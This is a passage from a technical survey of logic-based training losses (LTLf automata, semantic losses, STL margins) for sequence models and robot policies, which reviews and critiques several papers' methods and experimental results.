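Here p is the network's list of probabilities, G is the list of noise values and τ is the temperature. Suppose p is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for empty, bomb and goal, and the noise happens to be (0.2, 0.5, 1.1). The goal comes out largest, and the temperature decides by how much:

| Temperature | Empty | Bomb | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.083 | 0.608 |
| 0.7 | 0.264 | 0.041 | 0.695 |
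| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

The noise does not depend on the network, so once we have drawn it, the sample is a smooth function of the network's probabilities and has a gradient. A different draw could have made the ordinary cell or the bomb come out largest.

The training code feeds this soft symbol back into the network, gets probabilities for the next step and samples again until the sequence is complete. Mezini and colleagues warn that feeding back the raw probabilities, though simpler, could cause unpredictable behaviour because the network trains on definite symbols. A low temperature keeps the samples close to definite symbols but makes the gradient unstable, with values near zero for most draws and very large ones when two symbols almost tie. Raising the temperature smooths the gradient, but the network then receives blends such as "61% goal, 31% empty", which never occur in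 real sequences. Mezini and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 for their temperature-based sampling, which can still produce fairly blended samples.

### The global loss

The soft automaton gives each sampled sequence, or rollout, a score between 0 and 1. The global loss is the negative logarithm of the average score:

L_global = −log( (1/N) Σ_i score_i )

For example, rollouts with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05 have an average of 0.45 and a loss of 0.80.

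Blended samples can make these scores too generous. In an example from Mezini and colleagues, one rollout satisfies the rule about *a* and *b* but does not end, so a definite version would score 0. The soft version scores 0.17, mainly because its last step has 0.2 on the end marker. The other two rollouts score 0.8 and 0.02, where definite versions would score 1 and 0. The average happens to be 0.33 either way, for a loss of 1.11, but the errors won't always cancel.

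The order of the average and the logarithm matters. Taking the logarithm of each score first and then averaging would give 1.34 instead of 0.80 for the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05. The gradients differ even more. This table shows how quickly each version of the loss falls as one score rises:

| Score | Log of the average (global loss) | Average of the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
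| 0.05 | 0.74 | 6.67 |

The global loss falls by the same amount whether the worst score or the best score rises by 0.01. A policy that violates the rule badly in one of three rollouts can therefore have the same loss as a policy that scores a mediocre 0.45 on all three. Averaging the logs of the scores would instead concentrate training on the worst rollout, but a single score of zero would make the loss infinite.

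The global loss is the right choice for the stated aim because P(satisfied) is an average over sequences, though a developer who cares most about the worst cases might want a harsher loss. Mezini and colleagues define the average over several continuations of the same prefix. If the training code instead pooled rollouts from different starting points before taking the logarithm, successes from easier starting points could mask one from which the policy always fails.

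### Choosing between the two

The local loss trains on true prefixes (teacher forcing). According to Mezini and colleagues, this generally gives stable gradients with little noise. The global loss trains on the network's own output, which matches how the network will run after training, but the gradients are noisier and more sensitive to early mistakes. Averaging over several rollouts reduces the noise, though slowly. If the true probability of satisfaction is 0.45, an estimate from three rollouts that each either satisfy or violate the constraint has a standard error of about 0.29. Reducing that to 0.05 takes about a hundred rollouts.

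Sampling often misses rare violations. If a network breaks a rule once in a thousand sequences, about 99% of batches of ten rollouts will contain no violation. The local loss includes a bomb probability of 0.001 every time it is evaluated at a prefix where the bomb could come next, even if no bomb is sampled. This helps only if that prefix is in the training data.

The local loss also takes much less computation. Training on recorded sequences already requires the network's next-symbol probabilities, so the local loss mostly adds transition lookups in the automaton. For the global loss, the network has to generate N sequences step by step, and training has to backpropagate through all of them. Mezini and colleagues expect this to be slow for very long sequences. They suggest writing the formula over larger units, such as concepts instead of single words, but haven't tested this.

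The global loss works for any LTLf formula. It suits a pure reachability rule such as F(goal) better than the local loss does, because it rewards sequences that reach the goal as well as penalising those that stop early. For invariance, the local loss is usually the more natural choice. Reach-while-safe combines reachability and invariance, so using both losses together would make sense, but Mezini and colleagues leave that to future work. In their tests on noisy event logs, each loss on its own kept satisfaction close to 100%.

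### Combining the logic loss with the data loss

A network trained only on the logic loss could satisfy the formula with sequences that look nothing like the data. Training therefore minimises a weighted sum:

L = (1 − w) · L_data + w · L_logic

Here w is the logic weight. Papers usually call the setting α, but they differ on which loss it multiplies. Mezini and colleagues put α on the data loss, whereas Ansarifard and colleagues, who apply the global loss to policies, put it on the logic loss. A setting of α = 0.9 thus means a logic weight of 0.1 in the first paper and 0.9 in the second. In their main experiments, Mezini and colleagues use a logic weight of 0.25 for the global loss (α = 0.75) and 0.75 for the local loss (α = 0.25).

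Even with the convention settled, two losses with equal weights may not influence training equally. The local loss averages over the steps of a sequence, so a single penalty of 0.36 in an otherwise perfect 50-step sequence adds only 0.007. The global loss does not divide by length, and one fatal step can bring a rollout's score close to zero.

The weight also affects how much probability the network gives to violations when the data and the formula disagree. Suppose that after a certain prefix, 20% of the recorded agents step on a bomb and the rest do something the rule allows. The data loss alone is lowest when the network gives the bomb a probability of 0.2. Adding the local loss with logic weight w moves the minimum to (1 − w) × 0.2, which is 0.15 for a weight of 0.25 and 0.05 for a weight of 0.75. The logic loss therefore makes the violation less likely, but rules it out only if the data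 loss has no weight. A network that always picks its most probable symbol would avoid the bomb in all of these cases, but one that samples from its probabilities would sometimes hit it.

A formula that no trace can satisfy, such as F(goal) ∧ G(¬goal), contributes nothing to training. The soft automaton gives every rollout a score of zero, and every next symbol leads to a failing state, so v_t is always 1. Both losses are then −log 0, which is infinite. Training code usually avoids this by adding a tiny number inside the logarithm, which turns the loss into a large constant. Mezini and colleagues note that no change to the network's weights can reduce this constant, so the network learns only from the data loss. A conjunction of 56 rules can easily contain a conflict, and the training run would not necessarily crash. Checking beforehand whether the automaton can reach its success state from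 the start would reveal the problem.

The local loss has the same problem once a recorded sequence has permanently broken the rule. Every continuation then violates the rule, so v_t is 1 from then on, and the code has to cap the loss at those steps or skip them.

### Semantic and pseudo-semantic loss

The logic loss for sequences is related to the semantic loss, which Ahmed and colleagues credit Xu and others with introducing in 2018. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network's outputs satisfy a formula in ordinary Boolean logic, which has no temporal operators. The method assumes that the outputs are independent of each other given the network's input. It compiles the formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates with certain structural properties, feeds in the output probabilities, multiplies at each AND and adds at each OR. The result is the exact probability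 of satisfying the formula. The soft automaton does something close to this for LTLf, with the same independence assumption.

Autoregressive networks break the assumption that outputs are independent, so Ahmed and colleagues developed the pseudo-semantic loss. It samples one sequence from the network, then tries every possible symbol at each position, keeping the rest of the sequence fixed, and computes the network's probability for each resulting sequence. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 at each position gives the probability of each symbol there given all the others in the sequence, including later ones. The method then treats the positions as independent and uses the rescaled probabilities to evaluate the circuit.

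Consider a network that generates two-step traces with the following probabilities:

| Trace | Probability |
|---|---|
| empty-goal | 0.40 |
| empty-empty | 0.35 |
| goal-empty | 0.10 |
| empty-bomb | 0.05 |
| bomb-empty | 0.05 |
| bomb-bomb | 0.05 |

The true probability of reach-while-safe is 0.50, which comes from the traces empty-goal and goal-empty. Suppose the sample is empty-empty. With the second step fixed at "empty", the first step's probabilities for (empty, bomb, goal) become (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). With the first step fixed at "empty", the second step's become (0.44, 0.06, 0.50). Treating the two steps as independent gives a satisfaction probability of 0.54. The other five possible samples give values between 0 and 0.50, and the probability-weighted average over all six is 0.43. In this small case, the method is only slightly closer to the true value than the plain soft automaton, which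 gives 0.41.

The approximation describes the distribution only near a sample, and Ahmed and colleagues say it is unclear what guarantees it could have. Its advantage over Gumbel-Softmax is that the network processes only definite symbols. For an LTLf formula, the soft automaton could in principle replace the circuit, because the automaton is also exact when the steps are independent.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the loss on three tasks. In the first, a network had to generate a shortest path across a map from the game *Warcraft*. The loss raised the share of valid paths from 76.6% to 79.0%, and the share of shortest paths from 62% to 66%. On Sudoku puzzles with ten missing cells, correct solutions rose from 22.4% to 28.2%. The architecture had a larger effect on path validity than the loss, since a non-autoregressive network produced valid paths only 56.9% of the time, or 61.2% with the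 semantic loss.

The third task was to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, using a rule that forbade a list of offensive words. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic. The rate was 67.3% for the original model, 35.7% after fine-tuning on its own non-toxic output, and 20.1% when they added the pseudo-semantic loss. The rule covered only the listed words, but a separate classifier measured toxicity, so the drop suggests that the effect went beyond the list.

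The computation required grows with sequence length and vocabulary size. A 20-step sequence with 50 symbols needs 1,000 variants for every sample. For GPT-2, Ahmed and colleagues mapped all the harmless tokens in the rule to a single symbol, much as Mezini and colleagues later proposed for automata. Ahmed's group still lacked the computing resources for the full method, so they built the approximation from only 10 harmless and 470 toxic words.

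### STLnet's teacher and student

Instead of estimating a probability, a method from 2020 corrects the network's output and trains the network on the correction. Ma, Gao and colleagues, in *STLnet*, use it for networks that predict real-valued signals such as air pollution, with rules in signal temporal logic. The "student" is an ordinary prediction network. The "teacher" takes the student's prediction and finds the nearest signal that satisfies the formula, where the distance is the total change over all time steps. The loss is

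L = β · (distance from prediction to data) + (1 − β) · (distance from prediction to the teacher's version)

In one example, the signal must stay at or above 1 for four steps and be at most 5 during at least one of the last three. The student predicts (0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5), and the teacher changes this to (1, 6.1, 7.2, 1). The student therefore learns which values were wrong and by how much, which is more specific than a single score for the whole sequence.

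Developers can also keep the teacher after training and let it correct every prediction. Ma and colleagues tested both options on six synthetic datasets, each with its own rule. The teacher's corrections guaranteed 100% satisfaction. The student alone improved on every rule, but by very different amounts. With a recurrent network, satisfaction rose from 0.8% to 75.6% on one rule, but only from 59.5% to 61.9% on a rule about unusual cases, which were rare in the training data. With a transformer, satisfaction of that last rule rose only from 20.1% to 20.3%.

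Before training, STLnet expands the formula into a list of alternatives, each giving an allowed range for the values at particular time steps. This lets it find the nearest valid signal quickly. Mezini and colleagues translated their LTLf formulas into signal temporal logic and tried STLnet on them, but it ran out of memory while building the list. They give no figures for the attempt, but they attribute the failure to LTLf operators covering the whole trace, whereas signal temporal logic usually has short time windows.

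Counting the ways to satisfy one simple rule makes this plausible. The rule is that *b* must eventually follow every *a*, on a trace of ten steps. The first step can comply in eleven ways, because either *a* does not occur there or *b* occurs at one of the ten steps from there to the end. The second step has ten ways, the third has nine, and so on down to two. Multiplying these gives about 40 million combinations before removing duplicates, while the automaton for the same rule has two states.

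## Two transformer policies, and what independence from architecture requires

A soft automaton can read a generated event log directly because the log already consists of the symbols that a formula mentions, but a policy's trajectory must first go through a labelling function. Ansarifard and colleagues applied the global loss to two transformer policies with very different outputs. One supplied everything the automaton needed, and the other needed a second learned model.

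### Two ways to treat a trajectory as a sequence

Both transformers learn offline and treat reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, instead of estimating how much return each action will bring.

The Trajectory Transformer turns a trajectory into one sequence of tokens. Each step has a token for each coordinate of the state, then one for each component of the action, then one for the reward. In a grid where the state is a row and a column, one step takes four tokens: row, column, move and reward. Since the network predicts states as well as actions, it works both as a policy and as a model of the environment. Users normally plan with it by generating several possible futures and choosing one with a high predicted return.

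The Decision Transformer predicts only actions. Its input is the history of states and actions, plus a target return, which is the total reward the user wants from this point on. During training, the target is the return that the recorded agent then collected, so the network learns which actions preceded good and bad outcomes. At run time, the user sets a high target return and the network outputs an action. The environment then provides the next state, so the network does not need to predict it.

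Ansarifard and colleagues used greedy decoding for both networks, always taking the most probable token. This isolates the effect of training but removes the Trajectory Transformer's planning step. Without planning, the network imitates the most common behaviour in the data and cannot select actions for high return, so the baseline is weaker than the same network in normal use.

### What the automaton needs from the network

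At every step, the soft automaton needs a probability for each of its symbols that changes smoothly with the network's weights. The Trajectory Transformer can provide these probabilities because it generates the states. If there is a bomb at row 3, column 5, and a Gumbel-Softmax sample puts 0.9 on row 3 and 0.8 on column 5, the probability of *bomb* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Ansarifard and colleagues put this kind of translation in a "logic adapter", code that maps tokens to propositions and defines the end-of-trace marker.

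The Decision Transformer provides probabilities for moves. Suppose the agent has a bomb to its right, a goal above it and ordinary cells on the other two sides, and the network gives 0.7 to "right" and 0.1 to each of the other moves. The automaton has no transition for "right", because the formula is about where the agent is. The training code has to work out where each move leads:

p(symbol) = Σ_a π(a) · Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) · [x′ has the symbol]

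Here π(a) is the probability of move *a*, x is the current cell, and P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that the move leads to cell x′. The bracket is 1 if the symbol holds at x′ and 0 otherwise. If every move works as intended, the probabilities for (empty, bomb, goal) are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the gradient can flow from the automaton back to the move probabilities.

Ansarifard and colleagues obtained P by training a separate, differentiable model of the environment's dynamics, so the logic loss is only as accurate as that model. If the model wrongly gives "right" a 0.4 chance of reaching the bomb, the computed probability of reaching it falls from 0.7 to 0.28, and the loss barely discourages a move that is certain to be fatal. Over a whole episode, the model also predicts from its own earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate. Because the model learns from recorded trajectories, it is likely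 to be least accurate for moves that the recorded agents rarely made. If those agents usually walked onto bombs, the rare moves include those that the logic loss should encourage.

Whether a policy needs a dynamics model also depends on the formula. A Decision Transformer could supply the symbols for "never move left twice in a row" by itself, because that rule mentions only moves. It needs a dynamics model for *bomb* and *goal* because those propositions describe states.

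### Results on the bomb grid

The experiments cover invariance and reach-while-safe over a range of logic weights. This table gives the results in the workshop version of July 2026, with the best weight for each network and formula:

| Network and formula | Logic weight | Satisfaction rate | Reached goal | Hit bomb | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, invariance | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −1.345 |
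| Decision Transformer, invariance | 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −1.435 |
| Decision Transformer, reach-while-safe | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −1.345 |
| Decision Transformer, reach-while-safe | 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.870 |
| Trajectory Transformer, invariance | 0 | 0.353 | 0.018 | 0.647 | −0.929 |
| Trajectory Transformer, invariance | 0.8 | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.470 | −0.792 |
| Trajectory Transformer, reach-while-safe | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.647 | −0.929 |
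| Trajectory Transformer, reach-while-safe | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.650 | −0.903 |

With the invariance formula G(¬bomb), every non-zero weight stopped the Decision Transformer from hitting bombs. But it reached a goal in only half of the runs, which is unsurprising because the formula doesn't require it to. An agent that wanders safely until time runs out incurs the penalty at every step. If there were two runs, and the successful one earned about 0.87 as in the reach-while-safe experiment, the other must have earned about −3.7. A return that low would explain why the average fell slightly even though the policy no longer hit bombs.

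Adding F(goal) to the formula fixed the problem. With a logic weight of 0.6 or more, the Decision Transformer reached a goal safely in every run. At intermediate weights, some runs timed out and others reached the goal.

Little evidence supports these perfect scores. All the Decision Transformer's rates are 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that each trained network behaved the same way in every test episode. If so, extra episodes add little information, and the number of training runs matters most. The paper reports averages over three random seeds, but then says the network satisfied reach-while-safe "in both seeds". A goal rate of 0.5 also suggests two runs, because three all-or-nothing runs would average to 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

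The baseline was also very easy to improve on, since it hit a bomb every time. The paper doesn't report how the recorded trajectories were collected, how many of them reached a goal or what target return the Decision Transformer received. The baseline might have failed because the data were poor, the target was badly chosen or the network had not learned enough. A simpler fix, such as training only on trajectories that avoid bombs, might have worked too. Ansarifard and colleagues did not compare their method with this fix or with any established safe-learning method, and they leave the second comparison to future work.

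The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. On invariance, its satisfaction rate rose by 14.6 percentage points, while its bomb rate fell by 17.7. The 3.1-point difference comes from episodes that neither hit a bomb nor satisfied G(¬bomb), probably because their traces had no end marker, which counts as a violation.

On reach-while-safe, the satisfaction rate rose from 1.8% to 4.7%, and the bomb rate barely changed. The gain came from episodes that would previously have ended with neither a bomb nor a goal, whose share fell from 33.5% to 30.3%. More than twice as many episodes ended on a bomb as ran out of time, although Ansarifard and colleagues attribute the low satisfaction rate to the many agents that avoid bombs but run out of time.

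They don't explain the difference between the two networks. One possible cause is that the Trajectory Transformer can lower its logic loss without behaving more safely. Suppose it moves right with probability 0.7 and correctly predicts that this leads to a bomb. It can halve the predicted probability of hitting the bomb either by moving right half as often or by predicting that half of those moves miss the bomb. The second change only makes its predictions about the grid less accurate. The data loss penalizes this inaccuracy, but training on both losses could still leave some of it. The Decision Transformer can't lower its logic loss this way if its dynamics model stays fixed while the policy trains. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could do so by scoring the Trajectory Transformer's moves with the same fixed dynamics model.

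Greedy decoding could also explain why the Decision Transformer's results are all-or-nothing. A greedy policy changes its behaviour only when a different move becomes the most probable, so its results can switch suddenly even if the probabilities changed gradually.

### The June version

An earlier version of the paper, which Ansarifard and colleagues posted in June 2026, has the same Trajectory Transformer results but quite different ones for the Decision Transformer:

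| Decision Transformer | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline return | −1.460 | −1.345 |
| Invariance: weights that gave full satisfaction | 0.6 and 0.8 | every non-zero weight tested |
| Invariance: best weight | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Invariance: goal rate and return at best weight | 1.0, −0.780 | 0.5, −1.435 |
| Reach-while-safe: weights that gave full satisfaction | 0.8 only | 0.6 and above |
| Reach-while-safe: best weight | 0.8 | 0.9 |
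| Reach-while-safe: goal rate and return at best weight | 1.0, −0.780 | 1.0, 0.870 |

In the June version, weights of 0.4 or less made no difference and the network kept hitting bombs, but in the July version 0.4 was the best weight for invariance. The reach-while-safe returns are also hard to reconcile, because they differ by 1.65 even though the policy always reached a goal and never hit a bomb in either version. The July version gives no reason for the difference. Its policy may have taken a shorter route or reached a more valuable goal, or the reward settings may have changed.

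In both versions, a large enough logic weight stops the Decision Transformer from hitting bombs and, for reach-while-safe, gets it to the goal. The required weight differs between them, so neither gives a developer a reliable starting value. Both introductions list running time among the results, but neither version reports measurements of it.

### Three meanings of "architecture-agnostic"

Ansarifard and colleagues call their method architecture-agnostic, and in the June version they make the stronger claim that it is "entirely model-agnostic" for autoregressive networks. This could mean that the same loss formula applies to all such networks, that they can all use it through the same interface, or that they will all benefit from it.

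The paper supports the claim that the loss formula is independent of architecture. Both transformers minimise the same weighted sum, and the automaton's matrix arithmetic doesn't depend on how the symbol probabilities were produced. This independence is true almost by construction, and it would also hold for a recurrent or non-autoregressive network.

The June version's claim about the interface is too strong. It says that a network only has to estimate the probability of the next item in a sequence. A Decision Transformer does that for actions, but the automaton can't read its output. The July version adds that the network must expose a differentiable distribution over the automaton's symbols. It explains that the Decision Transformer meets this condition only with a learned dynamics model. Ansarifard and colleagues say that, unlike shielding, their method needs no knowledge of the environment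 beyond the constraints. With a Decision Transformer, the developer doesn't need to know the dynamics in advance, but the data must be good enough to learn them from.

The two networks benefited unequally. On reach-while-safe, one went from 0% to 100% and the other from 1.8% to 4.7%, with best weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Mezini and colleagues compared recurrent networks and transformers on event logs, but both kinds of network generate the formula's symbols directly, so the comparison doesn't test policies whose outputs need translating.

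### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy generates a whole trajectory or action sequence at once, starting from random numbers and removing noise in many small steps until the result is plausible. It doesn't produce the next-symbol probabilities that the soft automaton needs as input. But its outputs are real numbers, so a program can calculate the signed satisfaction margin of signal temporal logic (STL) from them and use a smooth version of that margin for training.

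Another difficulty is that a temporal formula must be evaluated on a finished trajectory, which the network does not generate during ordinary diffusion training. This training adds a random amount of noise to a recorded trajectory and trains the network to predict the noise.

In *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, Meng and Fan (2025) solved this for simulated driving by training in two stages. Their rules set a speed range, a minimum distance from other cars and limits on how far the car may stray from its lane. They first trained a diffusion model in the usual way, then froze it and trained a small add-on network, RefineNet, which corrects a trajectory only if it breaks the rules. The policy outputs turning rates and accelerations, which a known equation for the car's motion converts into positions. The Decision Transformer experiments used a learned dynamics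 model for the same purpose.

Without RefineNet, 7.8% of the generated trajectories satisfied the rules. When Meng and Fan trained RefineNet directly on the STL margin, this rose to 57.3%. Training it with a second loss, which also rewarded variety among the trajectories that satisfied the rules, gave 44.2%. Meng and Fan had also expanded the training data with trajectories from an optimiser that tried to satisfy the rules, but this alone did not raise the satisfaction rate. A plain diffusion model reached 5.0% when trained on the expanded data, compared with 7.8% on the original data.

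They also tested the policies in 26 difficult driving situations, where the car repeatedly generated 64 plans and took the first action of the plan with the highest margin. With the plain diffusion model, 16.8% of plans satisfied the rules, compared with 44.8% with the variety-seeking RefineNet. However, collisions rose from three to five, and the car left its lane in four trials instead of none. Also using the STL margin to steer generation cut collisions to two and lane departures to zero. The counts are too small to rank the methods, but they show that a policy can generate more rule-satisfying plans without driving more safely.

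Meng and Fan's comparisons also suggest that the benefit depends on the task as well as the network. One of their baselines was a variational autoencoder, a network that generates a trajectory in a single pass. Adding a loss for rule violations raised its satisfaction rate on the driving data from 1.8% to 33.5%, still below the diffusion model's rate with either version of RefineNet. On a second task, in which a person walks past a robot, the same addition raised the autoencoder's rate from 42.0% to 96.6%, while the diffusion model with RefineNet reached 81.1%. The autoencoder's trajectories were much less varied.

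Many robot policies use diffusion to generate only actions, so they have the same problem as the Decision Transformer. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) wanted a robot arm to keep a can within five degrees of upright. Their policy generated only arm movements, so they trained a separate "world model" to predict how the can would move. They used the gradient of the STL margin to adjust the actions at run time, without retraining the policy. Violations fell from 84% to 4% over 50 trials of one task, and the robot still delivered the can every time. Like a training loss, this method needs a differentiable prediction of the states because the policy doesn't generate them.

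Another option is to predict the symbols directly, without the states. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained predictor that estimates which outcomes, such as completing part of a task, are likely to follow a proposed sequence of actions. An automaton then uses these estimates to score the policy's proposals. A differentiable predictor of this kind could presumably also feed a logic loss during training, though this system uses its predictor only at run time.

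### Robot policies that see images

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot actions. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a temporal-logic loss on one of these models, π0.5, which generates short action sequences by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In their simulation, a quadcopter visits regions of a warehouse in a given order. They used ten warehouse layouts, six tasks and 3,000 recorded flights. Each test adds an STL rule about the quadcopter's position, such as staying below a certain height during a time window.

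The loss was fairly easy to calculate for the drone because the model's actions are target positions, the simulator moves the drone to them, and the rules are about position. Calculating it therefore didn't require a separate dynamics model to convert actions into states. The loss would be harder to calculate for a robot arm with rules about the objects it handles, as the can experiment shows.

Wang and colleagues compared five policies. The base policy never receives the rule. The second receives it as an input and imitates recorded flights that satisfied it. The next two add a logic loss to this imitation, with a standard weight and then double that weight. The fifth, Logic-VLA, uses preference training instead of a logic loss. The table shows the percentage of flights that satisfied the rule, followed by the percentage that completed the task:

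| Policy | Rules seen in training | Familiar rules with new numbers | New rule structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| Imitation with the rule as input | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation plus logic loss | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| Imitation plus doubled logic loss | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

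The logic loss clearly made the drone follow the rules more often but succeed at its task much less often. On familiar rules, doubling the loss's weight raised satisfaction by 2.6 percentage points and lowered task success by 23.5 points. In ColourBomb, the Decision Transformer could tolerate a logic weight of 0.9 because the reach-while-safe formula included the task of reaching a goal. The drone's formula covers only the extra rule, so a policy can satisfy it while flying to the wrong places.

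The form of the loss probably contributed to the problem, because it rewards a larger satisfaction margin without limit, even when the flight already satisfies the rule. On familiar rules, the policy with the doubled loss had an average margin of 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, yet it satisfied fewer of them. It flew further inside the limits than necessary on some flights and still broke the rule on others.

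Capping the margin removes the incentive to increase it further. In *Bridging Perception and Planning*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the loss term max(γ − margin, 0), which falls to zero once the margin reaches γ. Their autoregressive transformer takes camera images of a factory floor and an STL formula, and outputs a path as a series of positions. A path counted as successful if it satisfied the formula, avoided collisions and was physically possible for the vehicle. On the factory layout used in training, the success rate was 71.0% with γ at 0.2, 66.7% at 0 and 62.0% at 1.0. On three sets of new layouts, it fell to between 6.7% and 14.0%.

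Ye and colleagues did not train a version without the STL term, so we can't tell from their experiments how much it helped. To make training manageable, they also excluded negation, "until" and nested temporal operators from the formulas. These limits allow reach-while-safe if a basic statement can express "at a safe distance from the bomb", but they rule out "red, then later green".

Logic-VLA trains the policy on preferences between flights, so the formula does not appear in the loss. Wang and colleagues used an ordinary monitor to label recorded flights as satisfying or violating each rule. They then built 13,494 pairs, each with one satisfying and one violating flight for the same task under similar starting conditions, and trained the policy to prefer the satisfying flight. An extra term penalises the policy if it becomes worse at reproducing the satisfying flight. Without this term,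 the policy could widen the gap between the two flights by becoming worse at both, as long as it worsened more on the violating one.

This approach needs no symbol probabilities, no gradient through the formula and no dynamics model, so it requires less of the network than the logic loss does. But unlike the logic loss, it needs both good and bad examples of the same task. If every recorded agent in ColourBomb had ended on a bomb, there would be no pairs to train on. So far the evidence for Logic-VLA comes from one simulated drone and rules about its position.

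### Giving the policy the formula as an input

The formula affects the transformers of Ansarifard and colleagues only through the loss, so a new rule requires a new training run. A specification-conditioned policy instead receives the formula as an input, so a user can change the rule at run time. Guo, Zhou and Li proposed such a policy in *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It is a natural extension of the Decision Transformer, which already takes a target return as an input.

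Ansarifard and colleagues group that work with three other transformer methods for safe offline learning, which steer the policy by changing its conditioning inputs or by relabelling the returns in the data. Their own method changes the training objective and leaves the data unchanged. They also cite a 2023 method that combines the Trajectory Transformer with LTLf by deriving extra rewards from the automaton's states. They did not test their loss against any of these methods, so it is not known whether it would outperform a conditioned Decision Transformer on the same data.

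Giving the network the formula does not by itself penalise violations. The network has to learn from examples which behaviour goes with which formula, and it may ignore the formula if doing so barely affects its prediction error. In the drone experiments, imitation with the rule as an input raised satisfaction on familiar rules from 41.3% to 61.7%, about half of Logic-VLA's total improvement.

Part of that gain depended on how the network encoded the formula. Wang and colleagues represent each formula as a graph of its operators and first train an encoder to use this graph to predict the satisfaction margins of recorded flights. Without this step, imitation reached only 46.7%. *Vision-TL-Action* (2026) also feeds an STL graph to a trajectory generator, along with camera images. A simpler alternative is to write the formula as text in the robot's instructions. In Wang and colleagues' tests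 with the full preference training, text gave 66.5% satisfaction on familiar rules and the graph gave 82.0%. The gap was smaller when the rules had new numbers, with 70.1% for text and 74.8% for the graph.

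## Using signal temporal logic margins as a training loss

The driving, drone and factory experiments all used the satisfaction margin of signal temporal logic (STL) as a training signal. The margin is calculated directly from quantities such as distance and speed, so training on it needs neither symbol probabilities nor an automaton. But the training code must compute how small changes in the network's actions would affect the trajectory.

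### Calculating the margin

Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard rules for calculating a formula's margin from its basic statements, which compare a number g(x) with a threshold c:

| Formula | Margin at step t |
|---|---|
| g(x) ≥ c | g(x_t) − c |
| ¬φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
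| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ between t + a and t + b |

The margin of "until" combines these rules. Each step t′ in the time window gets a value, which is the smaller of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's smallest margin from t through t′. The margin of φ U ψ at t is the largest of these values. Under this definition, φ must still be true at the step where ψ becomes true, which LTLf does not require, so a formula such as "not at the goal until at the goal" is easy to satisfy in LTLf but impossible to satisfy here.

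Most papers call the margin "robustness", which can mislead because the margin describes only a single trajectory. A policy with large margins in a simulator might still fail with noisy sensors or a slippery floor.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from a bomb, and its clearances over four steps are 2.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 1.5 metres. Subtracting 0.5 gives margins of 1.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 1.0, and the margin for the whole constraint is the smallest of these, −0.2. Only the third step receives a gradient, because small changes to the other three clearances don't change the minimum.

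Suppose the robot must also get within 0.5 metres of a goal, and its distances from that goal are 3.0, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3 metres. The closest distance gives "eventually at the goal" a margin of 0.2. The margin of both rules together is still −0.2, so the goal has no influence on training. If the third clearance rises to 0.8 metres, the second step becomes the worst one and receives the whole gradient. The goal receives a gradient only once every clearance margin is above 0.2.

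The minimum also compares margins with different units. If the clearance margin is 0.2 metres and the speed margin is 0.3 metres per second, the clearance rule gets the gradient. If the developer writes clearance in centimetres, its margin becomes 20 and the speed rule gets the gradient instead. Both versions of the formula accept the same trajectories, so the developer has to choose the scales based on how they affect training.

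Evaluating a nested formula requires margins at many time steps. For example, "at some point, reach the charger and stay there for three steps" requires the margin of "stay for three steps" from every possible starting step. The STLCG software of Leung and colleagues stores this list of margins for each part of the formula. It starts with the basic statements and works outward, computing each operator's list from the lists of the parts inside it. Because STLCG builds the calculation in PyTorch, a deep-learning library, it can also compute gradients automatically. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the formula and at most quadratically with the length of the trajectory.

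### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Training usually replaces the exact minimum with a smooth one, which spreads the gradient over several steps:

smooth minimum = −(1/k) log Σ exp(−k · margin)

The sum runs over all the margins, and k sets the sharpness. Chevallier and colleagues' verified loss uses the matching smooth maximum, with 1/k written as γ. This table shows each step's share of the gradient in the clearance example:

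| Step | Margin | Exact minimum | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| **Margin of "always clear"** | | −0.2 | −0.205 | −1.00 |

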